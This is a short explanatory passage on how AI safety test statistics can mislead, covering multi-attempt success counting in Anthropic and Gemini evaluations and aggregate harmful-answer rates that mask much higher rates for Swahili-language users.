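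Repeated attempts can also make a rare failure look common. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that some of Anthropic's results count a task as a success if any of 30 attempts succeeds, while Google's Gemini tests allow 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts would succeed on 26% of tasks if given 30 attempts at each, but on 5% if given five.

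Even a precise rate can mislead users whose language makes up a small part of the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of English prompts and 10% of Swahili prompts, and the test prompts are 95% English and 5% Swahili. The developer would correctly report an overall rate of 1.45%, but the rate for someone who writes only in Swahili would be about seven times as high.
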